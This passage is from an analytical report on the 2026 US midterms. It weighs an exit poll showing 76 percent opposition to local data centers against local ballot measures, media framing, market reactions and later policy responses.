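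Lundry argued that naming data centers on the ballot also mattered. The restricting side averaged 76 percent in the 38 measures that named them and 64 percent in the nine that did not. But the nine included the five procedural rules, which averaged 51 percent, so the other four must have averaged about 80 percent. Those four were probably the rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, where voters knew the land was for a data center. The wording on the ballot apparently mattered less than whether people saw the vote as a decision about a data center.

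### Wilmington, Grove City and Harwood

In February 2026, Wilmington's city council rezoned four parcels, about 546 acres, from rural residential to light industrial for a proposed $6 billion data center. Residents petitioned for a referendum that would let voters overturn the decision. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, 35 percent of the number of voters in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

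The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but the referendum stayed on the ballot. The vote still mattered because industrial zoning could have made it easier for another developer to build a data center on the same land. About 80 percent voted against each of the four rezonings.

Voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed Issue 28 with 55 percent of the vote. The measure requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. It also sets standards for a project's effects on the community.

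The rule could also apply to a big factory or warehouse, so some people who wanted to keep data centers out might have voted no to avoid an election over every large employer. Others who were neutral about data centers might have voted yes because they wanted a say. The 55 percent therefore measures support for public votes more than opposition to data centers.

Harwood's measure was also about procedure. The town has fewer than 1,000 people, and Applied Digital was already building a data center there. According to Rogelberg, the mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company, and residents said they learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. Some formed a group, Voices of Harwood, and proposed an amendment to the city's charter.

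The Harwood amendment would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. It failed by 325 votes to 105, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. It would not have affected the Applied Digital project, so voters could not stop that data center by voting yes. Before the election, Mike Swartz, a leading supporter, said the amendment was "not supposed to stop growth", according to KFGO's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026).

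Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the amendment, arguing that it could affect other businesses and would be too expensive for such a small city. The local chamber of commerce and some residents paid for mailers against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Swartz also complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome, and said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary.

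The supporters had an obvious reason to blame the campaign and the summary, and it isn't certain that either changed the 3-to-1 result. But the amendment's text shows that voters in Harwood were not deciding whether they wanted data centers, so the result is weak evidence that people there liked them.

### What the bans can stop

Voting for a ban did not always stop a project. AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) reported that Vantage Data Centers dropped its plan in Oregon, Ohio, after 60.7 percent of voters there approved a ban. But in Piqua, it was unclear whether a similar ban would apply to a Meta data center, because the city had already signed agreements for it. Piqua's voters also recalled three city commissioners who had approved the project.

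A city's ban applies only to land inside its limits, and an 18-building Amazon site was just outside Trenton's. Granville had no proposed data center to stop, and organizers called their ban largely symbolic, but it won 82 percent of the vote, the highest share of the eight. The difference between the results in Oregon and Granville could mean that some people hesitate when a real project is at stake, but two towns are too few to tell.

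### Do the results confirm the 76 percent?

Supporters of data centers won only one of 47 local contests, which strongly supports the exit poll's finding that most people oppose a data center near them. If the country had been evenly divided, and the poll had found a large majority only because opponents were more willing to answer, supporters should have won more often. The votes are much less useful for checking whether the true share of opponents was 76 percent or, say, 68.

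The main problem is that the places that voted were not a random sample. Most voted because a company had proposed a data center, opponents had gathered signatures, or both. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a company proposed a gas plant in June to power a future data center next door. Opponents began a petition, and nearly 77 percent of voters then approved a ban on data centers in the city. According to *Inside Ohio's Revolt Against Data Centers* (Gearino, 2026), activists helped bring about votes in 10 Ohio communities.

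Places with less opposition were less likely to vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a rezoning collected about 2,800 signatures but needed about 5,000, so their referendum did not reach the ballot. Cities with strong opposition could sometimes be missing from the results too. Opponents in Independence, Missouri, also wanted a referendum, but a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not subject to one.

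The Morgan County result suggests that voters in at least some of these places were unusually hostile. Its 88 percent is higher than the 87 percent the exit poll found among Democrats, the most opposed party group, so no mix of Democrats, independents and Republicans with the poll's national rates could produce it.

Ohio is also heavily overrepresented, with 45 percent of the measures. It had a fierce campaign over data centers, and 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new ones in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Support also averaged 71 percent for the ballot measures that banned data centers above a size or power limit, most of which were in Ohio. But a permanent ban is harder to support than a temporary one, so the communities that voted were probably more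 opposed to data centers than the state as a whole.

More than 100 million Americans vote in a typical recent midterm, so the 260,000 votes came from at most about a quarter of 1 percent of voters. Fewer than 260,000 people cast them, because each Wilmington voter could vote on four measures. The small share would not matter if the places were typical. The exit poll interviewed fewer people but aimed for a representative sample.

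The poll and the ballots also measured different things. Some people who dislike the idea of a data center nearby may still think a ban goes too far, which would make the vote for restriction lower than opposition in a poll. Others may accept a data center but want a moratorium until the town has better rules, which would make the vote higher. The advisory questions came closest to the exit poll's question, and their 81 percent average was 5 points higher than the poll's result. One would expect a higher average if the places that voted were more hostile to data centers than the country as a whole.

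A national exit poll can match local ballot results and still be wrong. Suppose 68 percent of voters nationally opposed a local data center. A poll that overstated opposition by 8 points would show 76 percent, and so would the vote count in towns where opposition was 8 points higher than it was nationally.

The local votes are even weaker evidence about the gap between the parties, because local totals can't show how the members of each party voted. In the webinar discussion that Mills described, Nathaniel Persily said Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas that voted for restrictions. The exit poll found a 25-point gap. Both could be right, because Republicans who face a project in their own town may be more opposed than Republicans elsewhere.

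A fairer test would compare the ballot results with the exit poll answers of people in the same places. But if the poll's 80,000 respondents were spread evenly across the electorate, only about 200 of them would live in those places. With a design effect of 2, the margin of error would be more than 8 points. A sample that small could reveal a very large error in the poll, but it would be too imprecise to confirm the 76 percent figure.

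## How were the results reported, and who acted on them?

News outlets mostly reported the 76 percent figure correctly, but many headlines left out that it measured opposition to a data center in the voter's own community. The finding that 43 percent trusted neither party on AI seems to have received much less attention. By early December, few political or business decisions made after the election had a clear link to either figure.

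### How the figures spread

All the partners in the Voter Poll could start publishing at 5 p.m. Eastern time on election night, so no network had much of a scoop. CNN presented its figures of 76 and 43 percent as early results, NBC also released early results that evening, and PBS News posted the AP's account of the survey just after 10 p.m.

Dropping the word "early" made little difference to the accuracy of the 76 percent figure, since Lundry was still giving it for NBC and CBS on November 8. The 43 percent figure is harder to trace, partly because some accounts described the result without giving the number. For example, 650 KENI's *Early Exit Polls Show Voters See Midterms As A Rebuke* (2026), an article tagged as AI-assisted on the Alaska radio station's website, summarized NBC's early results as showing that voters thought Democrats would better handle the economy and health care, preferred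 Republicans on immigration, and "were split" on AI.

A reader who saw only the word "split" would probably picture two camps of similar size and would not learn that 43 percent answered "neither." But the word does suggest how the other 57 percent, who trusted one of the parties, divided. If it means that neither party had a clear lead, each would have had about 28 or 29 percent, and "neither" would have been the most common answer by about 14 points.

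The same article reported that almost one in five voters viewed neither party favorably. Even if all of them answered "neither" on AI, they would account for less than half of the 43 percent.

Readers could also confuse matching numbers from different questions. In NBC's early results, 43 percent of voters gave opposition to Trump as a reason for their vote. In the Massachusetts researchers' August survey, which Talking Points Memo published in late November, 76 percent of Democrats opposed a local data center. The exit poll's figure for all voters was also 76 percent, but its figure for Democrats was 87 percent.

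Other outlets repeated the networks' separate names for the shared survey. 650 KENI, for example, credited the "NBC News Exit Poll". CBS News ended a 2025 article on that year's results with a note that SSRS conducted the polling for six news organizations. Such a note is accurate, but people who don't read to the end miss it, and other outlets can easily leave it out when they summarize the story.

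NJTODAY.NEWS used the term "exit poll" for a Hart Research survey that was separate from the Voter Poll. The Hart survey was the basis for Climate Power's claim of a Democratic advantage on data centers.

### How outlets of different leanings framed the vote

CBS News stayed closest to the poll question. Its November 6 article specified that voters opposed a data center "in their community" and noted that the issue was not the most important one. But it went beyond the evidence in saying that the opposition had "benefited" Democratic candidates. The network's main exit poll story instead said that economic issues had hurt Trump's party.

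Fox Business, the financial channel of the conservative Fox network, based its report on the local ballot measures. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) fairly describes the places that voted. Another headline for the same page, about voters rejecting data center expansion "across US", is too broad for about 260,000 votes in 10 states, with nearly half the measures in Ohio. Fox was a partner in the Voter Poll, whose national sample would have better supported a national claim.

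Betz's summary also said the votes highlighted concerns about electricity costs and local control. Other polls do show those concerns, but the ballots didn't record why people voted yes or no.

*Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), published by the left-leaning news site The Intercept, used winning candidates and ballot measures to argue that, in the words of its headline, "People Hate Data Centers". As a description of public opinion, the headline leaves out location, which made a large difference in the Stockton poll of New Jersey voters. "Hate" is also too strong for many opponents, since fewer than half of adults in Gallup's March poll were strongly opposed even to a local data center.

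Mansoor wrote that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all taken tougher positions than their "incumbent Republican opponents". The Republican candidate in Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy, was not an incumbent, and he had called for a moratorium too.

The Intercept described voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". In The New American, a right-wing magazine, *Voters Revolt Against AI Data Centers, Rebuking Trump's Technocratic Agenda* (Kyrylenko, 2026) was similar, but contrasted Washington's technological ambitions with the wishes of ordinary Americans. As the networks described it, the exit poll question was about a data center in the voter's community, so a person could say no because of noise or traffic without meaning to rebuke anyone. Most people who voted for a Republican House candidate, and so for Trump's party, opposed a local data center.

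Reason's subheading wrongly said that a majority of voters had told exit pollsters that data centers were "a top issue". The article correctly said that a majority had called them a crucial or major factor. Data centers ranked last among the five factors for which Lundry gave NBC's figures. Reason also conceded that it would be "silly" to credit the Democrats' margins to one issue, but readers who saw only the top of the page would have missed that caveat.

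On November 4, Newsweek named data centers "the Big Loser of the Midterms", and on November 13 it published Mills's article under a headline that began "AI barely drove votes". Both claims can be true, because voters can reject data centers wherever they get the chance and still choose a senator for other reasons. The later headline is closer to what surveys found about the vote for Congress.

In its first article, Newsweek also wrote that two of the five Republican senators who had lost, "or 60 percent", had scores that made them AI "boosters", but two of five is 40 percent. The figure reaches 60 only if Darlene Graham is included, and Newsweek mentioned her for her AI donations, not her score. By Newsweek's own count, most of the defeated senators were not boosters, which weakens its conclusion that boosters were the most likely to lose.

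The article's summary called these lawmakers the strongest supporters of data centers, but the scores covered five areas of AI policy, and data centers were only one of them.

Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded more modestly that anger over data centers "helped fuel" Democratic victories. That still assumes the issue changed votes, but it leaves room for other causes.

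Some mistakes concerned the ballot measures. Lundry linked to a Bloomberg News story about the only town that had voted "in favor of data centers", but the vote in that town, Harwood, North Dakota, was about a review procedure. Talking Points Memo said voters had approved limits on data centers in 40 of 41 cases, "from California to Kansas to North Dakota", but North Dakota was the exception. According to Mills, voters had approved only 27 restrictions, and in the other 13 cases they had rejected proposals that would have helped data centers. Talking Points Memo also referred to a "ban on data center construction in Ohio", which could sound like a statewide ban, although Ohio's votes were all local.

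Accounts continued to differ after Mills's more cautious one. On November 23, Rasmussen Reports introduced its new poll by saying that opposition to data centers had a "huge impact" on the midterms. The poll found that 57 percent would oppose one in their area, but that figure doesn't measure how much the issue affected the election. Five days later, the summary of Edwards-Levy's analysis for CNN credited a coalition united against Trump and didn't mention data centers.

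### How campaigners and the industry used the results

Climate Power had urged Democrats since August to campaign on data centers, and it used the Hart survey to argue that the advice had worked. The Massachusetts researchers argued that public concern gave Democrats an electoral incentive to include AI regulation in their plans for the new Congress. Their argument doesn't depend on whether data centers won votes in 2026, since a popular policy can help a party in the next election even if the issue didn't decide the last one.

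Republican strategist Brent Buchanan of Cygnal used his firm's polling to argue that AI had barely mattered to the vote. Republicans had an interest in that conclusion, because it meant that supporting the industry had not lost them Congress. But participants in his focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some apparently wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When told that data centers supported GPS navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well and asked why anyone needed more.

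That reaction differs from the May poll by Napolitan News Service, in which more people favored a local data center than opposed one after reading about its uses. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but they suggest why telling people about those uses might not win their support. People may accept that existing data centers are useful and still see no benefit in another one.

Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, was wary of treating the opposition as a national mandate. He said during the same discussion that parts of the country wanted economic development, and he did not think "banning America from building these things" was a good idea. His caution deserves some weight because his party had more to gain from claiming a mandate. Nick Penniman of Issue One expected the issue to grow and said AI was only beginning to drive elections.

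Chow reported that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. One of them, Leading the Future, whose backers include technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with commitments of about $100 million, according to Mills. The results don't necessarily mean that the money hurt the candidates who received it. Leading the Future's affiliates supported candidates in both parties, and many Republicans would have lost in November anyway.

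Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor she wanted data center operators to take the result as a sign that they had done "a very poor job" of considering public concern. Mamo similarly criticized AI executives for warning publicly about job losses without explaining how the technology could benefit ordinary people. If he is right, paying for power lines would satisfy only some of the industry's critics.

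### What Trump said in November

Trump's best-known remarks on AI in November were about rules for the technology, not where companies could build data centers. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

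The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means a few limits on the most dangerous systems. Even so, the president and the public are far apart on regulation. In the October USC survey, 68 percent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

Trump's tone had begun to change before the election, so it would be a mistake to read the first remark as a concession to voters. In early October, he announced an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). The second remark, made 16 days after the vote, gave little sign that the result had made him more willing to regulate.

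### Did the election cause the fall in technology shares?

The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent to 24,315 on November 5, two days after the election, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). CBS News linked the drop to the election in the title of a video about stocks plummeting "as Americans rebuke data center development".

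Reuters gave a fuller explanation of the fall in tech stocks in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI projects, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. They had reason to care more about who would control Congress and the governorships than about an exit poll.

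The timing also makes the election an unlikely main cause. Traders knew on November 4 that Democrats had won Congress, but the steep fall came a day later. That fall left the index about 12 percent below its October record, and judging by the figures, more than half of that decline had happened before November 5. Investors might have sold some shares earlier because they expected a Democratic victory, but polls had pointed to one for months.

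If construction slowed, a chipmaker could lose sales, while a company that already owned many data centers might face less competition. A fall in the whole index combines these effects. A better test would compare companies that depended heavily on new American data centers with similar companies that didn't, in the hours when the election results became clear.

### What politicians and companies did next

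The most direct response came from Vantage Data Centers, which dropped its plan in Oregon, Ohio, after the city's voters approved a ban. Unlike an exit poll, the ban gave the company a legal reason to leave.

The governors-elect of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums on new data centers, according to Mansoor. They did so before the election, so the exit poll could not have prompted the promises. The poll could still help them defend their plans, since CBS News found large majorities against local data centers in every Senate battleground. None of the three could impose a moratorium before taking office in January.

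A moratorium may also change less in Texas than in the other two states. Desjardins and Anderson reported in August that Governor Greg Abbott had already paused construction, though other accounts described a milder order. Abbott said at the time that developers had "dug their own graves" by not working with the state and local governments. If construction had stopped, a moratorium under Gina Hinojosa, his opponent, would extend his policy.

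The exit poll supports a statewide moratorium only indirectly. Voters said they did not want a data center in their own community, but some would accept one elsewhere in the state. In an October poll, support for moratoriums also fell when companies offered concessions, so the governors may face pressure to accept conditions on data centers instead of a moratorium.

The most ambitious proposal in Congress also came before the election. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people) and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early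 December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

These plans address the dangers of AI itself, but the exit poll's clearest finding was about data centers near people's homes. A voter worried about electricity bills might not care whether Congress bans superintelligence. Since 43 percent of voters trusted neither party on AI, Democrats can't assume that opponents of data centers will support the party's other AI policies.

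Democrats will need Republican help to pass any major AI law that Trump opposes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate and at least 260 in the House. In the exit poll, 62 percent of Republican voters opposed a local data center, which gives some Republicans in Congress a reason to cooperate on that issue. The poll offers them much less guidance on AI more broadly.

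AI companies also made promises after the election that had no evident connection to it. On November 9, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries also signed, but the United States did not. The promises covered the safety of AI systems and did not address local concerns about data centers, such as water supply and power bills.
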